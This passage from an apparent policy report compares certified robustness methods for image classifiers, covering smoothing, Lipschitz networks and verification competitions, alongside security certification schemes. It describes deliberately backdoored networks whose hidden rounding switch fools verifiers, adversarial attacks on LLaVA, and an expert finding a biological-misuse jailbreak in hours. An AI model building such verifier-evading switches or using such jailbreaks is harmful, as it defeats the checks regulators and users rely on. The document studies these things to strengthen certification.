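Later work has tried to reduce the errors that remain after denoising. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for the noise that leads to the most misleading denoised images and train the classifier on them. They report a certified accuracy of 64% at a radius of 1, but they tested only 100 photographs, so the true figure could be from about 54% to 73%. On the same photographs, Carlini and colleagues' method with a fine-tuned classifier certified 59%.

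*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) combines the denoiser and the classifier in one network. The network certified 51.2% of 500 photographs at a radius of 1, slightly below Carlini and colleagues' figure. It is much faster, however, than a separate denoiser and classifier.

### The two methods at the same radius

| System | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 1 | Guarantee | Model runs per certificate |
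|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% | Certain, apart from rounding | 1 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 77.1% | 54.3% | 99.9% | 10,000 |
| *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* | at most 77.4% | 51.2% | 99.9% | 100,000 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 64% | 99.9% | 10,000 |

Smoothing also does better at LipNeXt's smaller radius of 0.14. Carlini and colleagues' system certifies at least 71.1% of photographs at that radius, because a certificate for 0.5 also covers smaller changes, while LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. On CIFAR-10, their best system certifies 65.5% at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42.

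Training data explains part of the difference, because Carlini and colleagues' classifiers were trained on larger image datasets. With a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 55.7%. But an older smoothing method that used no extra data certified 44.6% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, about twice LipNeXt's share.

In return, LipNeXt offers certificates that take little compute and do not depend on chance. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs with standard smoothing takes over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, or about 108 seconds per photograph. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up and higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing.

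Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security guarantees must be absolute. This seems too strict, because when the votes agree, the error rate can be reduced with little loss of certified radius. With 10,000 unanimous votes and a noise level of σ = 0.5, lowering the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius only from about 1.6 to 1.5. Photographs with divided votes or radii near the pass mark would lose more.

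Rounding can also make Lipschitz certificates false. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified certifier. The certificates failed because they were derived for exact arithmetic, while the network rounded its results. Someone who controlled the weights could obtain false certificates for ordinary test images. Murray's remedy is to calculate a limit on the rounding error and include it in the certificate.

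### Why accuracy falls

A Lipschitz network can certify an answer only if its score is clearly ahead of the runner-up's. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the certified radius as this lead divided by the product of √2 and the Lipschitz bound. With a bound of 1, a radius of 1 requires a lead of 1.41, while a radius of 36/255 requires only 0.2.

An ordinary network can amplify a faint texture until it determines the answer, but a network with a bound of 1 cannot. Suppose photographs of two dog breeds differ only by a pattern with an l2 length of 0.5. Moving from one photograph to the other can change the lead by at most √2 × 0.5, or 0.71, so their certified radii can add up to at most 0.5. The network may classify both correctly, but it cannot certify both at a radius of 0.3.

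Training has to create these leads deliberately. Brau and colleagues describe training objectives that penalize a correct answer if its lead is too small. The network must then give the same answer across a region around each training image, which uses capacity that could go toward telling similar images apart. For example, when Hu and colleagues trained the same 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt design for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255, its clean accuracy dropped from 57.0% to 41.0%.

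Smoothing lowers accuracy because the noise hides detail. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, clean accuracy was 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1. With 10,000 votes, a developer who needs to certify a radius above about 0.8 must use more noise than σ = 0.25.

### How much of the loss is avoidable

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when images with different right answers lie too close together, though Mangal and colleagues' evidence suggests that this is not the main problem on standard datasets. A small Lipschitz bound is not an obstacle in itself either. Brau and colleagues point out that, for two classes, the distance to the decision boundary has a Lipschitz bound of 1 and gives the largest possible certificate at every point. The difficulty is finding a good boundary and a network that approximates this distance.

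Better architectures might help. Researchers have designed versions of attention with a Lipschitz bound, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

Larger models help too, though slowly. Hu and colleagues tested LipNeXt at a radius of 1 on 400 of ImageNet's classes, keeping 32 layers and changing their width:

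| Width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |

The gains do not level off within this range, but doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters. At this rate, matching Carlini and colleagues' 54.3% on all 1,000 classes would take over 100,000 times as many parameters as the largest LipNeXt has. A straight-line projection that long is too unreliable to be a forecast, but it suggests that size alone will not close the gap. Clean accuracy also rose faster than certified accuracy, so the models classified a growing share of photographs correctly but without a certificate. Adding layers helped less. With the width fixed at 2,048, certified accuracy peaked at 26.9% with 64 layers and was 26.8% with 128.

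Training on more data may recover more of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding generated images to the larger model's training data raised its certified accuracy to 54.9%. Hu and colleagues have not yet trained LipNeXt on the very large sets of captioned images used for many modern vision models.

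Some of the accuracy lost to smoothing is avoidable, because it comes from using the same noise level for every image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose the level for each image, and proves that the certificate remains valid if the choice is constant throughout the certified region. On ImageNet, the system certified 17.0% of photographs at a radius of 2, where a fixed noise level of 0.5 certified none. At a radius of 1, however, it certified 48.0%, compared with 52.4% for the fixed level.

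### Robust training without a guarantee

Most of these certificates don't work for an assistant that answers in free text, but its developer can train it to resist attacks. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested this on LLaVA 1.5. They replaced its image encoder with one trained at large scale on attacked images and their captions, then trained the rest of the model on attacked images too. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of questions about images, where the attacker could change every pixel value by up to 8 grey levels.

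| Version of LLaVA | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | 54.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary encoder, rest of model trained on attacked images | 36.5% | 0% |
| Robust encoder | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Robust encoder, rest of model trained on attacked images | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The most robust version lost about five percentage points of clean accuracy, or 9% of the original figure. By the same measure, LipNeXt at its smaller radius loses 36% compared with BEiT, and Carlini and colleagues' system at its lowest noise level loses 7%. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but robust training does not seem to lose clearly less accuracy than smoothing. The main advantage of robust training is that it works for free-text answers. The attacks were also far larger than any certified radius, with an l2 length of up to about 18 in LLaVA's 336 × 336 images.

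The 30.2% is only an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a stronger attack could lower it. With an earlier robust encoder, accuracy was 25.9% under a simpler attack and 14.2% under the strongest one. Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to each image made the ordinary LLaVA about as resistant as the robust versions, but they warn that this does not protect against attackers who fully know the defence.

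### What a 40% pass mark would mean for users

Suppose a rule requires 40% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from a service that labels photographs like those in ImageNet. LipNeXt would narrowly pass.

| Photographs out of 10,000 | BEiT, uncertified | LipNeXt | Carlini and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without an attack | 8,860 | 5,700 | 8,280 |
| Right and certified | 0 | 4,120 | at least 7,110 |
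| Right but not certified | 8,860 | 1,580 | at most 1,170 |
| Wrong without an attack | 1,140 | 4,300 | 1,720 |

LipNeXt's users would get a wrong label for 43% of their photographs even if nobody attacked the service. Whether the protection is worth this depends on how common attacks are. If an attacker alters a share f of the photographs within the radius, and every attack on BEiT succeeds, BEiT labels 88.6(1 − f)% correctly and LipNeXt labels at least 57.0(1 − f) + 41.2f% correctly. LipNeXt is guaranteed to be more accurate only if f is above 43%. For Carlini and colleagues' system, the threshold is about 7.5%.

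This calculation gives every mistake the same weight. A company that screens images for banned content might reasonably accept many accidental errors to prevent a few that an attacker chooses. For an ordinary photo album, LipNeXt's extra errors would outweigh its protection against attacks.

The average certified radius can also hide which images are protected. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) found in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that common training methods raise this average while making models less robust on difficult images. A pass mark based on certified accuracy creates a similar incentive, since a service could reach 40% by certifying only the easiest photographs. A rule should therefore also set a minimum clean accuracy and require certified accuracy for each important class.

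The pass mark also has to fit the task. Hedayatnia and colleagues list a smoothing method that classifies handwritten digits with 99.2% clean accuracy and certifies 93.0% of them at a radius of 1, so a 40% pass mark would be far too low for such a simple product. On ImageNet, no Lipschitz network in Hu and colleagues' comparison could reach 40% at the same radius.

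## Whether certification works at the size and pace of deployed models

A minimum certified accuracy is useful only if someone can compute the certified accuracy of the deployed product and recompute it when the product changes. Exact verification tools are limited mainly by the size of the network. Randomized smoothing works with networks of any size but multiplies the computation needed for every answer. A proof can also fail to hold for the deployed product because the hardware rounds numbers in ways not covered by the proof.

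### Networks that exact tools can handle

The best evidence on model size comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020. Each task gives a tool a network and a property, such as "no change of up to 1/255 per pixel value alters this label". The tool must prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a round with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, which are sets of related tasks. The time limits for the tasks in each benchmark could total at most six hours. A correct answer earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 150, and running out of time scored zero, so guessing raised a tool's expected score only if the guess had at least a 94% chance of being correct.

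The July 2026 round had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular tasks, or 94%. The winner's results on seven of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies.

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
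|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet-16, a classifier for large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

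These shares do not apply to ordinary inputs. For the transformers and both object benchmarks, the task organisers had removed images that a simple method could already certify, so the remaining images were harder than average.

The number of parameters is also a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per property, though some let the attacker change only a single pixel. The transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters, and their designers had already cut them to two or three layers, yet 77 of their 200 properties remained undecided. Attention uses more complicated operations than ReLU, and linear bounds on those operations are looser.

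Road-sign classifiers are small enough for these tools, but no tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties. The classifiers correctly identified 82% to 96% of German road signs, and the attacker could change every pixel value by between 1 and 15. α,β-CROWN found successful attacks in 36 cases. A manufacturer with such a model would need to retrain it before certification could succeed.

Training for robustness doesn't guarantee that the tools will finish. Kaulen, who proposed one of the 2026 benchmarks, trained six image classifiers with a current method for certified robustness and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, which is over 830 hours of computing without an answer. On CIFAR-10 pictures with a limit of 2/255, the results for a narrow and a wide version of the same network were:

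| Version | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

If every image whose verification timed out were robust, the wide version would reach 74.6% certified accuracy and the narrow one 72.6%. The wide version might therefore be more accurate and more robust than the narrow one, yet fail a 65% pass mark that the narrow one meets.

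General-purpose assistants are much further from being certifiable. The smaller version of LLaVA 1.5, a modest model by current standards, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as VGGNet-16 and 90,000 times as many as the largest transformer in the table. It also runs once for every word or word fragment it writes, so a verifier would have to follow the effect of an altered image through hundreds of runs. The 2026 competition included one benchmark labelled multimodal, but the two leading tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its properties.

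A developer could instead verify a small filter that screens an assistant's inputs. The sentence filter in the table recognises, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns the sentence into 30 numbers, and the filter classifies those. Each property covers a box that contains the numbers for a sentence and for a set of rewordings. The proof does not cover the language model, which might turn a new rewording into numbers outside the box. Some of the 662 counterexamples may be points in the box that no real sentence produces.

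### How fast the tools improve and how often they err

Verification of small networks has become much faster. In 2017, Katz and colleagues took anywhere from seconds to days to check properties of the collision-avoidance networks, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 such tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task.

AI is also making the tools faster to develop. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. The tool came second in 2026 and settled 3,108 regular tasks with no incorrect results. A regulator should therefore not write today's size limits into a rule.

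Errors are still common. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN made one error, on a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples from ordinary attacks. The organisers usually don't know the correct answers in advance, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, far more than any other tool. Nobody refuted these results, but the organisers penalised ten of ACT's results on other benchmarks.

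Competing tools must already submit their counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require checkable proofs too. With such proofs, a regulator could also check a developer's result without trusting the developer's tool.

### NP-completeness and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Better tools will not make every exact check fast unless the famous conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and a single run of the network is enough to check a counterexample. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, which the conjecture rules out.

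One of the competition's benchmarks turns logic puzzles into neural networks. The puzzles are instances of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Each puzzle is a set of clauses with three conditions each, and the solver must make every variable true or false so that at least one condition in each clause holds.

A verifier that always finished quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly, because a ReLU network can check whether an input satisfies every clause of a 3-SAT problem. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" fails only when x₁ and x₂ are 0 and x₃ is 1. The neuron ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven, so a network with one such neuron per clause can count the failed clauses. Two more neurons per variable can detect values that are neither 0 nor 1, because ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input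 solves the 3-SAT problem if the network finds no failed clauses and no in-between values.

Many individual cases can still be solved. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles in the benchmark, some with dozens of variables, under time limits that averaged about 100 seconds.

Until October 2026, many results in computer science also relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(δn) for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI then announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in *Computational Complexity*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, discovered by an internal Claude model and formalized in the proof language Lean. In the running time 2^o(n), the exponent grows more slowly than n.

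The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) removes one argument against exact verification. If the hypothesis were true, the encoding of puzzles as networks would imply that worst-case verification time must grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Szeider points out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis has lost its premise.

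The proof that verification is NP-complete does not depend on the hypothesis, so it still stands. A method that is fast on every network would show that P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most researchers expect that P does not equal NP, but the question remains open.

The new algorithms do not provide a practical verifier either. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). The divisor √log n grows so slowly that doubling it requires raising n to the fourth power. Szeider calculated that the algorithm tries every combination unless its input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

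Even a practical version might not help, because describing a network's arithmetic bit by bit produces a very large puzzle. For a collision-avoidance network with 13,000 parameters, the puzzle would have hundreds of thousands of variables. Existing tools instead split cases on the network's 300 neurons, and usually on only some of them. The refutation therefore doesn't justify requiring exact proofs for large models now, but it does weaken the claim that such proofs can never become practical.

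### Computation for each query

Smoothing avoids this worst-case search but needs many runs of the model for each input. A service that answers a billion image queries a day would need 100 billion runs a day to classify each image by a vote over 100 noisy copies, and a trillion runs with 1,000 copies.

The number of graphics processors needed depends on the model. Suppose one processor can run a narrow classifier on 1,000 images a second. The timings for LLaVA 1.6 on four processors (2.8 seconds for 100 copies and 38 seconds for 1,000) give a rough estimate for a vision-language model.

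| Copies per image | Processors for a narrow classifier | Processors for LLaVA 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without smoothing | 12 | not measured |
| 100 | 1,160 | 130,000 |
| 1,000 | 11,600 | 1.8 million |

At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, voting over 100 copies would cost about $56,000 a day for the classifier and $6.2 million a day for LLaVA 1.6. These are the costs if every processor is always busy. A real service would need more processors to handle peaks in demand.

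The resulting protection is small. At a noise level of σ = 0.5 and an error rate of 0.001, 100 unanimous votes certify an l2 radius of 0.75, and 1,000 certify 1.23. In a 224 × 224 colour photograph, these radii cover changing every colour value by about 0.5 and 0.8 grey levels, respectively.

An error rate of 0.001 is also too high at this scale, since a billion certificates a day could include up to a million false ones. To expect no more than one false certificate a day, the service would have to lower the rate to one in a billion. The radius would then fall to 0.44 with 100 votes and 1.02 with 1,000 votes.

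A mandate can reduce the computation needed by requiring certified accuracy on a test set instead of a certificate for each query. Certifying 10,000 test images with 10,000 votes each would take 100 million runs of the classifier, or about 28 hours on one processor. The deployed product would still have to answer each query by vote, because the guarantee applies to the voting procedure. If it used 100 votes per query and abstained as often as Cohen and colleagues' classifier did with that number, it would decline to answer about 120 million of its billion daily queries.

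An embedded product cannot spread the work over a data centre. A car that takes ten pictures a second and votes over 100 copies of each must complete 1,000 runs a second on its own chip, and it needs each answer before the next decision. Lipschitz certificates suit this setting better because each takes only one run, but they reduce accuracy more. Exact verification of every picture is impractical. At the 21 seconds per image that Wang and colleagues reported for a digit classifier, a billion queries a day would occupy about 240,000 processors.

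### Proofs about exact arithmetic and products that round

A certificate usually describes a network that calculates with exact numbers, but computers typically round after each step. In the 32-bit format that many neural networks use, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0. Subtracting first gives 1, which is correct. The 64-bit format gives 1 in either order.

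A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and adds them in an order that depends on the chip, the software library and the number of images it processes together. As a result, competition organisers found in 2025 that some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another. Kaulen and colleagues scored the results both with no tolerance for rounding and with a tolerance of one millionth. A tool called SobolBox had 55 incorrect results with no tolerance and 437 with the tolerance.

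Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a dishonest developer could exploit such differences. They built sums like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ into a classifier for handwritten digits and used the result as a hidden switch. One version was right on 98.11% of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and on 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another was right on 98.11% when it processed images ten at a time and on 0.11% when it processed them one at a time, on the same graphics processor with the same software.

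They then ran eight well-known verification tools in ten set-ups on these networks. A tool passed only if it certified none of 100 images, because each network could misbehave in some environment.

| Hidden switch | Set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|
| Precision differs from the verifier's | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 10 of 10 |

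The hardest switch did not go off in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so it is more a weakness in the proofs than a demonstrated attack. The precision switch is more serious because it worked and every set-up missed it. But all of these networks were built to deceive, and the experiment does not measure how often rounding breaks the certificate of an honestly trained network. The results matter most to a regulator or buyer who receives a model from a seller with a reason to cheat.

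Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier has to take the product's hardware and software into account. Running the verifier at higher precision would not help, because it would still analyze a network that the product does not run. If the product always adds numbers in one known order, a verifier that follows the same order, precision and rounding rules can give a valid guarantee. If the order varies, the verifier has to cover every possible order, and the researchers suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard.

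It is much easier to bound the rounding error loosely for every order of addition than to find the worst order. When a computer adds n numbers in any order, the rounding error is at most about n − 1 times the sum of their absolute values times a constant, which is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit floating-point numbers. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, this limit is about 2 × 2²⁵ × 2⁻²⁴ = 4. The exact result is 1, so a certifier that allowed for this much error would refuse the certificate.

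Murray's remedy for false Lipschitz certificates takes the same general approach. How many certificates it preserves depends heavily on the product's numerical precision. For a hypothetical layer that adds 1,000 numbers whose absolute values total 100, the rounding error is at most about 0.006 in 32-bit arithmetic. If the chip did all the additions in 16-bit arithmetic, that limit would be about 49, and the remedy would preserve hardly any certificates.

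PyRAT, which came third in both competitions, accounts for rounding in its own calculations. Its developers guarantee this only for ordinary processors, but the tool uses graphics processors for large networks. Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT, but their proof applies to methods like PyRAT's when the deployed model may add numbers in a different order from the verifier.

Another option is to verify the program that runs the network, with every operation in its actual order and precision. This closes the gap most directly, but it adds detail to an already hard problem, so it is most realistic for small embedded models on a fixed chip. These models could also use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled whole numbers. Whole numbers give the same sum in any order as long as none becomes too large to store, and Szász and colleagues consider fixed-point arithmetic a promising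 route to guarantees that hold in practice.

### Changes that require a new certificate

A certificate applies to one version of a model, and even a small update can make it false. The classifier 3a + 4b − 5 has a score of 8 and a certified radius of 1.6 at the point (3, 1). If an update changes the formula to 3a + 4.5b − 5, the score rises to 8.5, which suggests higher confidence. But the length of the weight vector rises from 5 to 5.41, so the radius falls to 1.57. The old certificate of 1.6 is now wrong, and a test on unaltered inputs would not reveal the error.

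Any change to the weights should therefore trigger recertification. The work depends on the method, as these estimates for a test set of 10,000 images show:

| Method and model | Time on one processor |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz certificates for a narrow classifier, at 1,000 images a second | 10 seconds |
| Smoothing with 10,000 votes for the same classifier | 28 hours |
| Exact verification of the wide CIFAR-10 network | More than 16 days for the timeouts alone |
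| Smoothing with 1,000 copies for LLaVA 1.6, with one fixed prompt | 18 days |

A developer can divide this work among many processors, and 100 of them would finish even the slowest job in less than five hours. The developer could therefore recertify a narrow product after each monthly update. For an assistant, the computing time grows with the number of prompts, and certifying LLaVA 1.6 for 1,000 different prompts would take almost 50 processor-years per update.

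Developers often quantize a model after testing it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs faster or fits on a smaller chip. The quantized model is a different function, so the original certificate does not automatically apply to it.

A developer can sometimes adjust the old certificate instead of starting again. Suppose someone proves that quantization changes each class's score by at most 0.01 for every permitted input. The top class's lead over the runner-up then shrinks by at most 0.02. For a network with a Lipschitz bound of 1, this reduces the certified radius by at most 0.02/√2, or about 0.014, so a radius of 0.14 would become about 0.126. Comparing the original and quantized models on test images would not be enough, because an attacker can search for an input on which they differ more.

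A new chip or software library doesn't change the weights, but it can change the order and precision of the arithmetic. If the certificate includes a rounding limit that covers the new hardware or software, it remains valid. Otherwise the developer has to recalculate the limit. Even a change in how many images the product processes together should be treated the same way, given what happened to the digit classifier.

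For a model that reads text, a certificate like those for LLaVA 1.6 depends on the prompt as much as on the weights, since it holds for only one prompt. Most assistants also receive instructions from the company that deploys them, which the company can edit at any time. Changing one sentence of these instructions could alter the votes on every image. Recertification would be practical for a product with one fixed prompt, but not for an assistant whose users write their own.

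An inspector also has to know which version of a model a certificate describes. The certificate could include cryptographic hashes of the weights, the built-in instructions and the software that runs the model. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, so the inspector could compare the hashes on the certificate with those of the product on sale. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for an assistant that runs on the company's own servers. They would need access to the servers or a technical way to confirm what runs there.

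## What existing security and safety certification requires

Regulators already certify encryption products and aircraft software, which, like AI systems, change after approval and can fail in unforeseen ways. Two of the main schemes, Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3, deal with attackers, while aviation rules deal mainly with accidents. None of them normally requires a proof that the whole product is secure or safe.

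### Common Criteria and its EU version

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The manufacturer first writes a security target, which identifies the product and version, the assets to protect, the threats, the security functions, and the assumptions about how customers will use the product. The certificate covers only what the security target describes. If the target assumes honest administrators, for example, the certificate gives no assurance against a dishonest one. For common types of product, a template called a protection profile makes it harder for manufacturers to write an undemanding security target.

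The EU's version of Common Criteria certification, EUCC, is set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). The regulation's recitals explain that Common Criteria relies on third-party evaluation and has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Higher levels require more evidence about the product. Only the top two require formal methods. EAL6 requires a mathematical model of the security policy, and EAL7 also requires a formal description of the design. At every level, evaluators carry out penetration testing, in which they attack the product themselves.

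EUCC grades products mainly by the attacks they can resist. Common Criteria has five grades of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. Under Article 4 of the regulation, a "substantial" certificate covers grade 1 or 2, and a "high" certificate covers grade 3, 4 or 5. A manufacturer can therefore earn a "high" certificate, the EU's highest, without proving anything formally.

Evaluators rate each attack by the effort, knowledge and resources it needs, as QIMA's *Mapping EUCC to Common Criteria* explains. The standard's evaluation manual turns these into points. An invented attack might score as follows:

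| Factor | What the attack needs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two weeks to a month | 4 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted design documents | 3 |
| Access to the product | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 |

The attack scores 18 in total. Grade 3 requires a product to resist attacks that score up to 13, and grade 4 raises the limit to 19. A product vulnerable to this attack could pass at grade 3 but not at grade 4.

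One leading AI assistant would have failed such a standard at every grade. AISI's experts needed about 7 hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in its model. On the same scale, an attack by an expert who works for less than a day, with public information and an ordinary account, scores 6 points, and even grade 1 requires resistance to attacks that score up to 9. To pass grade 1, the model would have had to resist such an expert for more than two weeks.

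### A key-storage chip under evaluation

A chip that guards the keys in an EU digital identity wallet shows how an evaluation works. The EU's wallet rules call for an EAL4 evaluation and a vulnerability analysis comparable to AVA_VAN.5, which combines a middling level of documentation with the hardest attacks. The process runs roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer writes a security target, usually from an existing protection profile, and hires an accredited laboratory.
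2. The laboratory checks the target for gaps, studies the design documents and source code, and inspects the sites where the manufacturer develops and makes the chip.
3. It repeats some of the manufacturer's tests and adds its own.
4. It attacks the chip. For example, evaluators measure the chip's power use for traces of the key, or fire a laser at it to make it skip a password check.
5. A certification body reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate, normally for at most five years.

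Evaluations at this level commonly take six months to two years and cost hundreds of thousands of euros, not counting the manufacturer's own preparation. That is tolerable for a chip that stays on sale for years, but a developer who updated a model every month would have released 12 newer versions by the end of a one-year evaluation.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists monitoring, vulnerability management and disclosure as duties the manufacturer has for as long as a certificate is valid. When a product changes, the manufacturer analyses the effect on security. The certificate can remain valid after a minor change, but a major change requires a new evaluation of the affected parts. ENISA also notes a December 2025 amendment that covers this procedure and the certification of product series. A similar rule might suit a developer who sells several sizes of one image classifier, but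 each set of weights would still need its own robustness certificate.

### FIPS 140-3 and its laboratories

FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and stores keys. An independent laboratory checks that the module implements government-approved algorithms correctly and protects its keys. It does not check that the algorithms themselves are secure, which nobody has proved. RSA, for instance, relies on large numbers being hard to factor, and the evidence for this is that decades of public attempts have not produced a fast method.

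In cryptography, the security of the algorithm is a conjecture, and the laboratory checks the implementation. A robustness certificate rests on a theorem, but its implementation can be flawed, as the deceptive networks built by Szász and colleagues showed. Governments protect their own data with unproved cryptographic algorithms, which weakens the argument that a mandate should accept only proof. However, those algorithms stay fixed while experts attack them for years. Attacks on language models succeed at a much higher rate, and the models change too often for a similar record to accumulate.

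Under NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, US federal agencies must treat data protected by an unvalidated module as unencrypted. They may not use a module whose validation NIST has revoked. A full validation lasts five years. On September 21, 2026, certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list, and agencies may now use those modules only in existing systems (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*).

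NIST also assesses the laboratories that do the testing. Its *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) requires each laboratory to have at least two staff who have passed an exam of about 100 questions, which they normally retake every four years. An applicant laboratory may also have to test a sample module so that assessors can judge its work. Laboratories receive penalty points for poor submissions, including five for a security flaw in a module they submitted. The programme recommends suspension at 12 points within two years, so three such flaws would be enough. When someone reports a fault in a validated module, NIST investigates how the laboratory tested it and may remove the certificate. A robustness mandate could copy this system almost unchanged. An examiner could give each laboratory a classifier with known adversarial examples, or a certifier with a hidden bug, and see whether the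 laboratory finds the fault.

FIPS 140 may discourage vendors from updating validated modules. Ryan Hurst, a security engineer, analysed 415 of these modules in *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* and found no recorded public update after the initial validation for 324 of them, or 78%. The absence of a public update does not show that a module has an unpatched flaw. A reader, Peter Hesse, replied that the rules punish vendors for fixing old code, because a changed module goes back into a queue that can take a year or more. A developer with an expensive robustness certificate would have the same reason to postpone a repair. Regulators could reduce this incentive for narrow models by accepting automatic recertification, which takes hours or days of computing.

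### HAWK and the December 2026 disclosures

Two events in 2026 tested how cryptographic certification copes with new attacks. The first concerned HAWK, a digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the model found a symmetry in it that nobody had exploited before.

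The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but their keys would have had to double in size to regain the intended security. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). No deployed product used HAWK, so the review process had worked as intended.

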